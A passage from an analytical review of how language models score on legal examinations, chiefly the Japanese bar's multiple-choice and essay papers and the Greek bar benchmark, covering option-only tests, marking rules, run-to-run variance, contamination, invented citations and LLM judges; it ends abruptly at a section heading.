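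The risk that a model can answer from the options alone depends more on their wording than on the subject, and it is greatest when each option is a complete statement of law. Ovcharov repeated the test on *LEXam*, a set of Swiss university law examinations, where GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 per cent with the question hidden. The options there only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". Japan's numbered combinations of true and false statements work the same way. Sums of money, as in the inheritance question, also reveal little.

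In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested models on Professional Law, a set of questions in the style of the US bar examination from the general benchmark MMLU. When they hid the question and showed only the answer options, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 82.1 to 54.6 per cent. When they kept the question but replaced the right option with a statement that no option was correct, it scored 37.6 per cent. They conclude that the models rely on patterns in the options. But MMLU is old and public, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. US bar questions also often ask for the best of four answers, so the next best can be a defensible choice when the best is removed.

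### Moving and adding options

The order of the options mattered a good deal for early models. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), GPT-4 scored 66.1 per cent on MMLU's Professional Law. It scored 12.7 points lower with the least favourable order for each question and 12.1 points higher with the most favourable, so the order could decide whether GPT-4 was right on about a quarter of the questions. The researchers used the answer key to find these extremes, and an ordinary shuffle would change the total much less.

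Ordinary shuffling of the answer options seems to matter little for newer models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), it had no meaningful effect on accuracy on the US law school admission test, which tests reasoning and not law. Six of the eight models scored 92 per cent or more with the options in their original order, and the other two, both small, scored below 64 per cent. Position can still matter when a model is uncertain. With the Ukrainian questions hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2 per cent when the right option came first and 65.0 per cent when it came last.

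More options make guessing and elimination harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.2 per cent on the four-option LEXam questions in Ovcharov's test, and 52.4 per cent on a sixteen-option version in *LEXam* (2025). Corrected for blind guessing, the scores are about 52 and 49 per cent, so most of the drop may come from fewer lucky guesses. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different prompts and perhaps different questions.

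### Changing a decisive fact

Changing a fact in a question would show directly whether a model used the facts, which none of these tests does. In the inheritance question, the correct answer would change from 2.25 million to 1.5 million if the widower had paid for both sons to study, but would stay the same if the shop had been a restaurant. A model that applies Article 1173 should change its answer only in the first case.

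*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU questions reworded to refer to things indirectly, a change that should make no difference. Accuracy in law fell by 19.8 points on average. This figure is imprecise because the test had only 100 questions spread over six subjects.

The closest experiment on changes that should alter the result uses Chinese criminal cases instead of examination questions. For *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 short cases from criminal-law fact patterns. Some of their changes are decisive, such as making an intentional act negligent or moving a sum across a legal threshold. Others, such as changing the defendant's wealth, should not matter. They report that existing models often react to irrelevant changes and confuse related crimes. One of their measures counts any new answer after a decisive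 change as a success, so a model could get credit for moving from one wrong crime to another. They also check whether the new statute is correct.

A lawyer would need to confirm the answer to each altered examination question. Researchers could then give credit only when a model answers both the original and the altered version correctly, which would cut the chance of earning credit by random guessing from one in four to one in sixteen.

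## The Japanese multiple-choice paper

The Japanese bar examination gives credit only for getting several linked judgements right, which few benchmarks do. Most of the 77 questions on its multiple-choice paper contain three to five statements, and a single mistake can lose a candidate all the points for a question. Researchers have tested models both on the separate statements and on whole questions under the official rules. One model scored highest on the separate statements but failed two of the three whole papers it was given.

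### How the examiners mark it

The paper is worth 175 points: 75 for civil law and 50 each for constitutional and criminal law. Under the Bar Examination Committee's rules, *司法試験の方式・内容等の在り方について* (2018), it tests specialised legal knowledge and legal reasoning, mainly on basic points. It counts one eighth as much as the essays in the final result.

The 2026 constitutional law questions, in the Ministry of Justice's *短答式試験問題集［憲法］* (2026), come in three formats. In ten questions, worth 3 points each, the candidate enters a 1 or a 2 for each of three statements, usually to mark it correct or incorrect. Eight questions, worth 2 points each, also have three statements, but the candidate picks one of eight numbered combinations of true and false. The other two, also worth 2 points each, have five statements, and the candidate picks the correct pair or the incorrect pair, depending on the question.

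Only the first format allows partial credit. As Shin (2026) explains in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, an answer with one mistake loses 2 points and an answer with two mistakes loses all of them, so a set of three statements earns 3, 1 or 0 points. A criminal law answer key from the preparatory school BEXA, *刑法の正解及び配点*, shows the same rule for larger sets, with 4 points for a perfect answer and 2 for an answer with four right.

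Shin gives an example from 2024 with five statements on forgery and counterfeiting. According to one, a buyer who pays with counterfeit notes commits both fraud and the crime of using counterfeit money. This is incorrect, because Japanese courts treat the fraud as part of the crime of using counterfeit money. The full answer is 22121, where 1 marks a correct statement and 2 an incorrect one. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 21121, was wrong only about the buyer, and got 2 points. Another version answered 21122 and got no points, although it judged three statements correctly.

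The committee sets a new pass mark every year. The figures below come from a summary by the preparatory school LEC, *令和６年司法試験短答式試験の結果を受けて* (2024), and from the Ministry of Justice's results for 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Pass mark (of 175) | Average of all candidates |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 108 | 119.3 |
| 2020 | 93 | 109.1 |
| 2021 | 99 | 117.3 |
| 2022 | 96 | 115.7 |
| 2023 | 99 | 118.3 |
| 2024 | 93 | 112.1 |
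| 2025 | 81 | 102.1 |
| 2026 | 99 | 118.1 |

The pass mark is lower when the paper is harder, and between 74 and 82 per cent of candidates passed in each of these years. A model's total therefore means little without the year, since a score of 96 passes in 2024 but fails in 2026. The 2024 paper was also harder, so a model's distance from the human average is a better basis for comparing years.

The committee says it requires at least 40 per cent in each subject to check for minimum ability in all of them and to discourage lopsided study. In 2026, 424 of the 3,822 candidates with marked papers fell below the minimum in at least one subject, including 315 in constitutional law.

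### What one mistake costs

If a model has a 90 per cent chance of judging each statement correctly, regardless of how it did on the others, it will get all five statements in a set right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). The next table shows the share of the points it would earn in each format.

| Format | 90% of statements right | 80% of statements right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Statements scored separately | 90% | 80% |
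| Three statements, partial credit (3 points) | 81% | 64% |
| Five statements, partial credit (4 points) | 75% | 53% |
| Three statements, one combination (2 points) | 73% | 51% |

Real errors are probably not independent. The statements in a question usually concern one topic, and a model that is weak on that topic may get several of them wrong. This clustering raises the model's total, because two mistakes in one question lose fewer marks than one mistake in each of two questions. If a model gets 90 per cent of statements right, the share of five-statement sets with no mistakes could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if every mistake fell in a different set, to 90 per cent, if the mistakes filled whole sets.

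Questions that ask for a pair are easier to answer with partial knowledge. In a 2026 question on the independence of judges, the candidate must find the two correct statements out of five. The options are (1, 2), (1, 5), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). A candidate who is sure that statements 1 and 3 are wrong can eliminate every option except (4, 5) without judging the other three statements.

### One statement at a time

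JBE-QA removes both effects because its 3,464 items are separate true/false statements, so a mistake affects only one item and there are no answer options to provide clues. Cao and colleagues tested 26 models on it, closed-book. The best, Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning, reached an F1 of 0.861 after seeing four solved examples. GPT-5 scored 0.794 without examples, and the best open model scored 0.731, not far above the 0.645 that always answering "true" would score.

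Some of the differences in score come from answer format rather than legal knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.055 without examples because it added an explanation to nearly every answer instead of giving only a digit. With four examples to follow, it scored 0.751.

A single statement can still need several steps. None of the 26 models correctly judged one about a man who lives alone in a house that he owns and has insured. He burns it down for the insurance money, endangering the public, and the statement is that he is guilty of arson of an uninhabited building belonging to another person. This is true, although he lived in the house and owned it, because "uninhabited" means that nobody except the offender lives there, and Article 115 of the Penal Code treats an insured building burned by its owner as if it belonged to someone else.

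Answers can also go out of date, as in JEC-QA. BEXA's notes on the criminal law paper describe a statement about inciting someone to commit the crime of insult. When the examiners set it, the penalty for insult was so light that incitement was not punishable. Parliament later added imprisonment, which made incitement punishable, so BEXA rewrote the statement for its students.

### Whole questions

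In January 2026, Shin tested models on the paper in its original form. He assembled 460 complete questions from 2019 to 2024, gave GPT-4.1 extra training on the first five years, and used the 2024 paper as the test. The models had to give only the answer. For self-verification, Shin then showed each model the question and its own answer, and told it to change the answer only if it was clearly wrong.

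| Version of GPT-4.1 | Average of three runs | With self-verification |
|---|---:|---:|
| No extra training, five examples | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Trained on JBE-QA statements | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Trained on whole questions | 92.3 | 94.7 |

The reported score of 96 is the best of three runs. The other two scored 94 each, so all three were above the pass mark of 93 for the total score. The average human candidate scored 112.1 that year, according to the ministry's *令和６年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果* (2024).

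The paper's title overstates how much self-verification helped. GPT-4.1 with no extra training and no examples averaged 67.0. Training on whole questions added about 25 points, and self-verification added 2.4 more.

The model trained on JBE-QA did slightly worse than the untrained one, although it had about six times as many training items as the best version. Shin concludes that learning statements separately does not teach a model to judge them together. A simpler problem, confusion over the answer format, may explain much of the result. JBE-QA uses 1 and 0 while the examination uses 1 and 2, and on one three-statement question this model replied with four digits.

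The constitutional law scores also suggest a problem with the format. Before self-verification, both untrained versions and the one trained on JBE-QA averaged 8 of 50 points. Random guessing would earn about 10 on a paper with the 2026 mix of questions, and a model that judged 70 per cent of statements correctly would earn about 20 from the three-statement questions alone. Self-verification raised the JBE-QA model's average to 21, more likely by repairing badly formed answers than by supplying missing knowledge of constitutional law.

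### Four runs of the same system

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same system can give different answers each time it takes the paper. Shin (2026) measured this effect in *XLaw-JP-27B*, published in October. The system is a small open model built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and runs on one graphics card. For each question, a search program supplies up to ten statute articles and five case summaries. Shin also trained the model on 150 of its own correct answers to the 2019 to 2023 papers, along with some contract reviews.

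One system's totals differed by 10 to 16 points across four runs on the same paper, enough to decide whether it passes. An early version with a simpler search program averaged 103.8 in 2026, above the pass mark of 99, but its worst run scored 94.

Shin also combined the four runs by voting, taking the most frequent answer to each question. This helps when the runs repeat the right answer but make different mistakes.

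| System | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model, closed-book, one run | 79 | 88 |
| With the simpler search, one run | 104 | 105 |
| With the improved search, average of four runs | 111.8 | 108.3 |
| The same, by vote | 123 | 118 |
| With extra training, average of four runs | 115.0 | 115.8 |
| The same, by vote | 129 | 130 |
| Pass mark | 93 | 99 |

On the 2025 paper, the final system averaged 105.0 and scored 120 with voting. In 2026, 1,305 of the 3,398 candidates who reached every subject minimum scored 130 or more, so the final system would have been in the upper half.

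Shin estimates that the simpler search adds 17 to 25 points and voting adds 10 to 15. The 25-point figure comes from comparing two single runs from 2024, and the run with the search happened to score high, at 104. Four such runs averaged 96.8, which would reduce the gain to about 18 points.

Voting does not remove the uncertainty either. The improved search lowered the untrained model's voted score from 126 to 118 on the 2026 paper but raised it from 108 to 123 on the 2024 paper. Testing on the 2026 paper alone would have wrongly suggested that the improved search hurts, and testing on the 2024 paper alone would have exaggerated its benefit. The average of the four runs rose in both years, which is better evidence that the improved search helps.

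Even with repeated runs, 77 questions are a small sample. The extra training raised the voted score by 12 points in 2026, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 26. On the thousands of statements in JBE-QA, the gain from the same training was clearly above zero. Separate statements are therefore better for detecting a small improvement, although they are a weaker guide to whether a model would pass.

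Scores on individual statements can also rank models in the wrong order for the full examination. On a shared sample of 200 JBE-QA statements, the Japanese model Qwen3-Swallow 32B did best, with a correlation of 0.660 between its answers and the key, compared with 0.537 for XLaw-JP. On the full papers, Swallow got 96, 85 and 82 points in one run per paper and failed in 2025 and 2026, while XLaw-JP, with its answers decided by vote, passed every year.

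Part of the reason is that Swallow reasons at length about each statement. This helps when a question has only one statement, but on questions with five it often reached the limit on answer length, and about 12 per cent of its replies contained no usable answer. In 2026 it left nine civil law questions unanswered in this way. Correct answers to all nine, at the usual 2 points each, would have raised its score to about 100, just enough to meet the required total but still well below XLaw-JP's single-run average of 115.8.

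### Enough points, but not in every subject

A system can exceed the overall pass mark and still fail by missing the minimum in one subject. On the 2025 paper, XLaw-JP's four single runs scored between 98 and 113, above the pass mark of 81. Two of them still failed because they earned 18 and 19 of the 50 points in constitutional law, where the minimum is 20. The vote earned 26 in that subject. The Ministry of Justice reports in *令和７年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果* (2025) that 586 human candidates also fell below the constitutional law minimum.

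The next table compares the system's voted scores with the human averages for 2024 and 2026 combined.

| Subject | XLaw-JP (% of points) | Average candidate (% of points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Civil law | 87 | 66 |
| Criminal law | 80 | 74 |
| Constitutional law | 49 | 57 |

Human candidates also find constitutional law the hardest of the three subjects to score in. According to the ministry's table of marks by subject, 181 candidates got full marks in criminal law in 2026 and six did in civil law, but nobody did in constitutional law. The system's scores vary more between subjects than the candidates' do, and its total is above the human average only because its civil law score makes up for its constitutional law score.

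The order of subjects is almost reversed on separate statements. Cao and colleagues found that constitutional law was the best or second-best subject for every model they tested. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning scored 0.905 on the Constitution, 0.816 on the Civil Code and 0.715 on the Penal Code.

Shin suggests that the search is the cause, since it mostly retrieves statutes and the constitutional questions depend on court decisions. Format could also contribute. XLaw-JP earned 86 per cent of the points on questions that require a pair but only 33 per cent on those that require a combination of true and false. The 2026 constitutional paper had eight combination questions and only two pair questions, so the low scores for the subject and for the format may partly reflect the same wrong answers. Scoring one model's constitutional answers both by statement and by whole question would show how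 much of the reversal comes from the marking.

### Errors that remain with the right article

A better search can only help with mistakes the model makes because it lacks the relevant law. To estimate how many mistakes would remain with a perfect search, Shin used 511 true/false statements on the Civil Code from COLIEE, a competition for legal search and reasoning programs that draws on the bar examination. Each statement comes with the article that decides it. The model judged 64.8 per cent correctly closed-book, 79.5 per cent with the articles its own search found, and 80.6 per cent with the correct article.

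The search therefore did almost as well as a perfect one, but the model still misjudged about one statement in five. If its errors at that rate were independent, it would get only about a third of five-statement sets entirely right.

Shin concludes that reasoning limits the system on the bar examination more than missing law does. This is persuasive for civil law, although an article may not settle a statement without the court decisions that interpret it. The conclusion is harder to extend to constitutional law, the system's weakest subject, because the test contains no constitutional statements. Shin himself attributes the remaining gap in that subject to knowledge found in case law.

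Some of the errors also depend on how long the model may reason. On a sample of 400 JBE-QA statements, turning on the model's longer reasoning mode raised the correlation between its answers and the answer key from 0.606 to 0.710. On the 2026 paper, the same change lowered the score from 88 to 58, because the length limit cut off 27 per cent of the answers. With a larger limit, longer reasoning might improve both results.

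### Checking an answer again

Shin's two studies found different effects from self-verification. In the January study, it raised the average score of every version of GPT-4.1 that he tested it on. In the October study, he showed the newer system the official text of each article it had cited and asked it to check its answer. It changed 173 of its 1,232 answers. It corrected 38 wrong answers, changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the other 91 cases. The voted score stayed at 126 on the 2026 exam and fell from 108 to 102 on the 2024 exam.

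The difference between 38 and 44 could easily be due to chance, so the October result is evidence that the check did not help, but not that it does harm. Shin attributes the result to the high share of citations that were already valid, between 91 and 96 per cent, which left the model few errors to correct and many valid citations it could wrongly doubt.

The two systems also produced their first answers differently. GPT-4.1 had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the check was a second attempt at the question and a chance to fix the format. The October system worked through the statements in about 2,300 tokens before answering. Only the October check supplied the text of the law in its instructions. Running the same check on one model, with and without reasoning in the first answer, could show which of these differences matters.

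Judging each statement separately and having a program assemble the answer did not help the October system either. With this method it scored 120 in 2024 and 116 in 2026, about the same as a single ordinary run. When the model is given the whole question, it can use the options to rule out some combinations, as a candidate does with the pairs.

### Old papers and new ones

Japan's past papers and answer keys are public, so contamination is a risk here too. A model may have memorized that the answer to a particular question is 5 without being able to work out which statements are correct, and it would lose that advantage on a new paper. It may also have learned something less specific, such as a preparatory school's explanation of the question, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary legal knowledge.

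Shin checked for contamination by testing the base model on exam papers from different years, closed-book and without the extra training. If the model had memorised answers, it should do best on the papers that had been public longest. The years differ in difficulty, so the table also compares each score with the human average.

| Year | Base model | Points below the human average |
|---|---:|---:|
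| 2019 | 94 | 25 |
| 2020 | 79 | 30 |
| 2021 | 89 | 28 |
| 2022 | 86 | 30 |
| 2023 | 69 | 49 |
| 2024 | 79 | 33 |
| 2026 | 88 | 30 |

The 2020 score can be calculated from the average that Shin reports for the first five years. In every year except 2023, the model scores 25 to 33 points below the average candidate. The gap on the newest exam paper is in the middle of that range, so the model probably has not memorised most of the old answers.

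This test could miss a smaller effect. Each score comes from one run, and runs of the same system differ by 10 points or more, so a 5-point advantage on the old papers would not be detectable. The papers up to 2024 had all been public for at least two years and could be equally contaminated, so the only real comparison is with the 2026 paper, and even that appeared before the base model's release. The test also covers only one model, and finding no sign of contamination in Qwen3.8 is not evidence about GPT-4.1 or Claude.

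A paper that candidates sit after the last date of a model's training data avoids most of these problems, because its questions and key did not exist when the data was collected. Japan produces a new paper every year, with an official key and thousands of human scores for comparison. However, companies do not always publish the last date of their training data. A system that can search the internet would also have to be blocked from pages that discuss the new paper.

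New papers repeat old points of law. Shin's collection of past questions includes the false statement that Article 31 of the Constitution always entitles a person to notice and a chance to respond before an administrative decision. The 2026 paper includes a differently worded false statement on the same point, based on the same Supreme Court decision. A model that had learned the answer to the first could get the second right. Candidates ordinarily prepare this way, and it is a problem only when someone takes the score as evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar questions.

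### Scores near the maximum

The multiple-choice paper is of little use for measuring much stronger models. Shin ran Claude Opus 5.5 for reference, and it scored 173 points on the 2024 paper and 171 on the 2026 paper. The best human scores in those years were 166 and 167, and the 2026 average was 118.1. A Japanese company reported that its commercial legal search product scored 169 on the 2025 paper, on which the best human score was 167.

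Under the marking rules, the smallest possible loss is 2 points, so Claude lost points on exactly one question in 2024. The 4 points it lost in 2026 came from one or two questions. The drop from 173 to 171 does not show that the newer paper was harder for the model, because a model with a 98 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would vary by about that much from one paper to the next. For the same reason, the difference between 171 and 175 is too small to rank two models.

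High scores also make it harder to detect memorized answers by comparing results on old and new exam papers. A model that would score 171 out of 175 without having seen the answers can gain at most 4 points by recalling them, which is too little to detect.

The paper can still separate small models. The open models in Shin's comparison scored from 82 to 130 points in 2026 with the same search program. This is useful to a law firm that must keep its documents on its own computers. Repeated runs can also separate strong models, because ten runs produce 770 answers instead of 77. A model that misses a different question each time has a reliability problem, while one that always misses the same question probably has a gap in its legal knowledge or disagrees with the key, and a lawyer could check which by reading the question.

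When a model scores near the maximum, refusals can affect its score as much as mistakes do. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) tested four models on Japan's licensing examination for pharmacists. It counted refusals as wrong in the overall score but also calculated each model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Reporting both figures for a legal examination would show whether a model lost marks by answering incorrectly or by refusing to discuss, for instance, how a person committed a crime.

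The reasons behind the answers also still vary. XLaw-JP chose the right option in all four runs of a 2026 question about a person who looks after someone else's affairs without being asked. In one run, which earned full marks, it correctly applied Articles 697 and 702 of the Civil Code to two of the statements. For another statement, it cited by docket number a Supreme Court decision that was not in the material it had received and that Shin could not verify.

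## Written answers in the Japanese and Greek examinations

Written legal examinations require candidates to give reasons, which multiple-choice examinations do not, and language models have scored very differently on two of them. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty gave three models an average of 25.6 out of 100 for essays on Japanese bar questions. On the Greek examination, the best model averaged 8.4 out of 10, above the average human candidate. GPT-4o, which was tested on both, averaged about 17 out of 100 on the Japanese questions but reached the pass mark of 6 out of 10 when two Greek lawyers marked its answers to the 2024 Greek questions. Both results are hard to interpret without knowing what the questions demanded, what the researchers supplied with them and how the graders marked.

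### The steps of a written answer

In the Greek case about the dermatologist, which Chlapanis and colleagues print in full, the candidate must say who is liable for a patient's burns and under which provisions. Antonis, a 20-year-old student, wants skin tags removed from his face. The dermatologist recommends first washing the skin with diluted acetic acid to reveal hidden growths. The dermatologist's assistant of many years takes a bottle from the shelf and applies the liquid. She stops as soon as Antonis complains of pain, but the bottle contained pure acid and he has third-degree burns.

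1. **Issue.** There are three possible grounds of liability: the assistant's mistake, the dermatologist's responsibility for his employee, and his own carelessness with the acid. The third is easy to miss because the story is mostly about the assistant.
2. **Rule.** Article 914 of the Civil Code requires an unlawful act, fault, damage and a causal link between the act and the damage. Breaking the general duty of care is enough to make an act unlawful. Article 922 makes an employer liable for damage that an employee unlawfully causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.
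3. **Application.** The assistant did not check the bottle before using it, and the acid burned Antonis. She was working in the dermatologist's clinic, for his benefit and under his instructions. He had neither labelled the acid clearly nor warned her about it.
4. **Conclusion.** She is liable under Article 914. He is liable under Article 922 for her act, under Article 914 for his own, and for breaking his contract with Antonis.

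A multiple-choice version could offer four answers: nobody is liable, only the assistant is liable (Article 914), only the dermatologist is liable (Article 922), or both are liable under their respective articles.

| Step | What the options would give away |
|---|---|
| Issue | That the employer may be liable for the assistant. The candidate never needs to think of his own carelessness. |
| Rule | Both article numbers. The candidate does not have to state what the articles require. |
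| Application | Nothing directly, but the candidate can choose an answer without mentioning the unchecked bottle. |
| Conclusion | Every conclusion the candidate has to consider, with a one in four chance of guessing right. |

Examiners give little credit for identifying the issues alone. The 2023 Japanese constitutional law essay was about a plan to change survivors' pensions, and a character in the question pointed out three problems with it. One was that widows and widowers would qualify at very different ages. Many candidates addressed all three problems, but the examiners write in the Ministry of Justice's *令和５年司法試験の採点実感（公法系科目第１問）* (2023) that this did not earn high marks without a proper discussion of precedents and legal scholarship. Some candidates misread the task and defended the plan where the question asked for criticism. In a 2025 insolvency question on undoing a bankrupt person's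 earlier transactions, the examiners mainly assessed whether candidates applied each legal requirement to the facts, according to the ministry's *令和７年司法試験の採点実感（倒産法）* (2025).

### Three models on the Japanese essays

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 21 questions, one from each of the seven compulsory subjects in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The questions are long. In one question from the wider dataset, a trader agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen, to be handed over at the seller's warehouse in exchange for payment. Candidates read nine numbered facts and must say, with reasons, whether the seller can claim the price. That part of the question alone is 700 or 800 words long in English.

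Each model answered every question under three conditions: with the question alone, with sample questions and answers from earlier years, and with those samples plus the text of relevant statutes. The prompt included an instruction to apply the law in force on the examination date, which avoids the outdated answers that affect JEC-QA. Each of the seven experts marked one subject, judging every answer as a whole.

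| Average mark out of 100 | Question alone | With samples | With samples and statutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

The experts rated 162 of the 189 answers "poor" (below 42), 17 "adequate" and 10 "good". None reached "excellent", which starts at 75.

Human candidates fail if they score below 25 per cent in any group of subjects, whatever their total. The groups are public law (two papers), criminal law (two) and civil law (three), plus an optional subject. In 2025 candidates also needed 770 points overall, about half the maximum, according to the ministry's *令和７年司法試験の採点結果* (2025). If the models' average marks are added up by group, only Claude 3 Opus with samples and statutes reaches 25 per cent in all three compulsory groups, with 50, 35 and 30 per cent. With the same help, o3 falls just short in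 criminal law, at 24.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because Choi and colleagues could not reproduce the official marking.

The experts commented on 104 answers, 36 from models that saw only the question and 68 from models that also saw samples. Complaints about form, such as fragments in bullet points, fell from 28% of commented answers without samples to 6% with them. Complaints that an answer applied the law to the facts poorly fell much less, from 36% to 29%. The models evidently learned more from the samples about what an answer looks like than about how to work through a case. Supplying the statutes reduced complaints about missing or wrong ones from 11 of 32 answers (34%) to 6 of 36 (17%). Comments were optional, though, so an answer without a complaint may still have had the fault.

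Giving the models statutes raised Claude's average by 6.7 points but the other two models' averages by about one point each. Precedents helped far more on the Korean essays, where the strongest models recovered about a third of the marks they had lost without them. The two studies used different models, materials and grading, so their results do not show that precedents are more useful than statutes.

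### Invented authorities

A law graduate then checked all 3,016 references to laws and precedents in the Japanese answers. A reference counted as false if its name or number did not match a real law or precedent, or if it misquoted one. Of the references to laws, 14.8 per cent were false, as were 66.9 per cent of the references to precedents.

| Model | References per answer | False references per answer | Share false (%) |
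|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 0.7 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 12.7 | 1.5 | 11 |
| o3 | 28.7 | 8.6 | 30 |

GPT-4o made the fewest false references, partly because it cited so little. o3 averaged nearly nine false references per answer but still earned much higher marks than GPT-4o. An expert who marks an essay as a whole may reward its structure and argument without looking up every case, so the mark is a poor guide to whether the citations are reliable. Supplying the statutes reduced the share of false references from 31 to 23 per cent for o3 and from 18 to 5 per cent for Claude.

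The marks also differ greatly by subject. Across all models and conditions, answers averaged 37 in constitutional law and 9 in civil law. The models may have been worse at civil law, or its grader may have marked more strictly. Each subject had only one grader, so it is impossible to separate the two effects. Comparisons between models within a subject are safer because the same expert marked all the answers.

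### How the Greek benchmark works

Chlapanis and colleagues tested 13 models on 310 questions from 65 exam papers covering civil, criminal, commercial and public law and the rules of the legal profession. Greek law rests on statutes rather than precedents, so a good answer cites the articles that decide the question. The models also had to cite the numbered facts they relied on. The examination does not require this, but it makes answers easier to check. Each answer had to be one short paragraph, a much smaller task than writing an essay for the Japanese examination.

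The official committee gives each answer a single mark from 1 to 10, without explicit guidelines. The researchers divided this into three marks, also from 1 to 10, and took the average:

- The facts mark drops if the answer omits a decisive fact or relies on irrelevant ones.
- The citation mark drops if the answer omits the right article, cites a wrong one or misinterprets the law.
- The analysis mark depends on whether sound reasoning leads to the right conclusion. The grader is told not to deduct here for errors already penalised under the other two.

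GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded all the answers.

| Model | Overall | Facts | Citations | Analysis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.40 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.32 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.71 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.63 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.33 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama-Krikri 8B | 6.24 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

All six models did worst on citations, although the text they received included the right articles. Only two of the 13 models failed, both small.

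The official committee gave the average human candidate 7.78 and the top 5 per cent at least 8.87. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 appear to beat the average candidate, but only a language model marked their answers. Two Greek lawyers marked five other models on the 2024 questions, and none reached the human average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 7.55, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 7.52. The claim that any model beats the average candidate therefore depends entirely on the LLM judge's marks.

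The judge's marks do not seem greatly inflated. It scored Claude 7.71 and o1 7.77 on the whole set, slightly above the lawyers' marks for 2024, although the questions differ. If Gemini's marks were inflated by the same amount, it would still be ahead of the average candidate. The lead also depends on the subject. Gemini was 1.7 points above the human average in civil law but 0.4 below it in commercial law. Most of that variation comes from the human marks, which range from 6.80 to 8.70 across subjects, while Gemini's stay between 8.27 and 8.62.

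### The search that the models were spared

The prompts gave the models the relevant chapters of the codes, which human candidates had to find themselves. For the dermatologist case, the prompt contained the chapters on torts, contracts and employment, two chapters on civil procedure and two parts of the Constitution.

Beta, Chlapanis and colleagues (2026) tested this missing step in *GreekBarRetrieval*. For 283 of the Greek questions, they had search programs look through 6,308 articles from all the codes for those cited in the official solutions. The best program used a Google model that compares texts by meaning. On average, its first 100 results contained 77 per cent of the articles needed for a question. BM25, the word-matching method used in the Korean search experiment, found 36 per cent.

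In one of their cases, a heart patient in crisis goes to the only pharmacy open overnight, and the pharmacist refuses to give him life-saving medication because of a personal dispute. Another man tries to give the patient the medication and hits the pharmacist when the pharmacist gets in the way. Under the official solution, the pharmacist committed attempted homicide by omission because he had a special duty to act, and the other man was lawfully defending the patient. The search is hard because a query for "pharmacy" and "medication" is unlikely to find the articles on attempt, omission and defence.

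When a language model first rewrote each question and its facts as a short list of legal terms, BM25 found 60 per cent of the articles instead of 36. Choosing those terms requires recognising the legal issues, which is the first step of case analysis, so much of the difficulty of the search lies in that step. Letting the model read the results and search again, up to ten times, raised the figure to 67 per cent. GreekBarBench removes part of this work by giving the models the right chapters. Beta and colleagues did not have models write answers from the search results, so it is unclear how far the Greek marks would fall without the chapters.

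### Testing the LLM judge

Chlapanis and colleagues tested the judges separately. The two lawyers marked answers by five models to 87 questions, and seven candidate judges marked the same answers. The researchers then asked whether each judge agreed with the lawyers about which models were better, and how clearly. For every pair of models, they calculated a p-value, which is low when one model's lead is too large to be a likely result of chance. The agreement score, called soft pairwise accuracy, is the average over all pairs of

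1 − |p(lawyers) − p(judge)|

If the lawyers' marks put one model clearly ahead (p = 0.02) but the judge's marks leave more doubt (p = 0.30), that pair counts for 0.72.

Each judge graded once with general instructions and a model solution, and once with a rubric as well. To make the rubrics, the lawyers used different colours to highlight the facts, citations and analysis in each solution, and marked the essential words.

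| Judge | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The rubric helped the stronger judges but made Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano worse. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.856 against the two lawyers' combined marks, which contain less random error than either lawyer's marks alone. That score is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.85 that the lawyers scored against each other, and Nagl points out that such comparisons are rarely like for like.

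Soft pairwise accuracy also does not measure how high the marks are. A judge that added a point to every answer would get the same score, because the gaps between the models would not change. The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.1-mini can rank models, but weaker evidence that a model deserves to pass or beats the average candidate.

The judge and the lawyers can still disagree about a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly concluded that both the dermatologist and his assistant were liable, and cited Articles 914 and 922. The human score was 10 out of 10, while GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, gave it 8 because the answer never mentioned that the assistant had failed to check the bottle. The criticism is fair, since this failure is what makes her careless, but a lawyer may have considered it obvious from the rest of the answer.

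### How far human graders disagree

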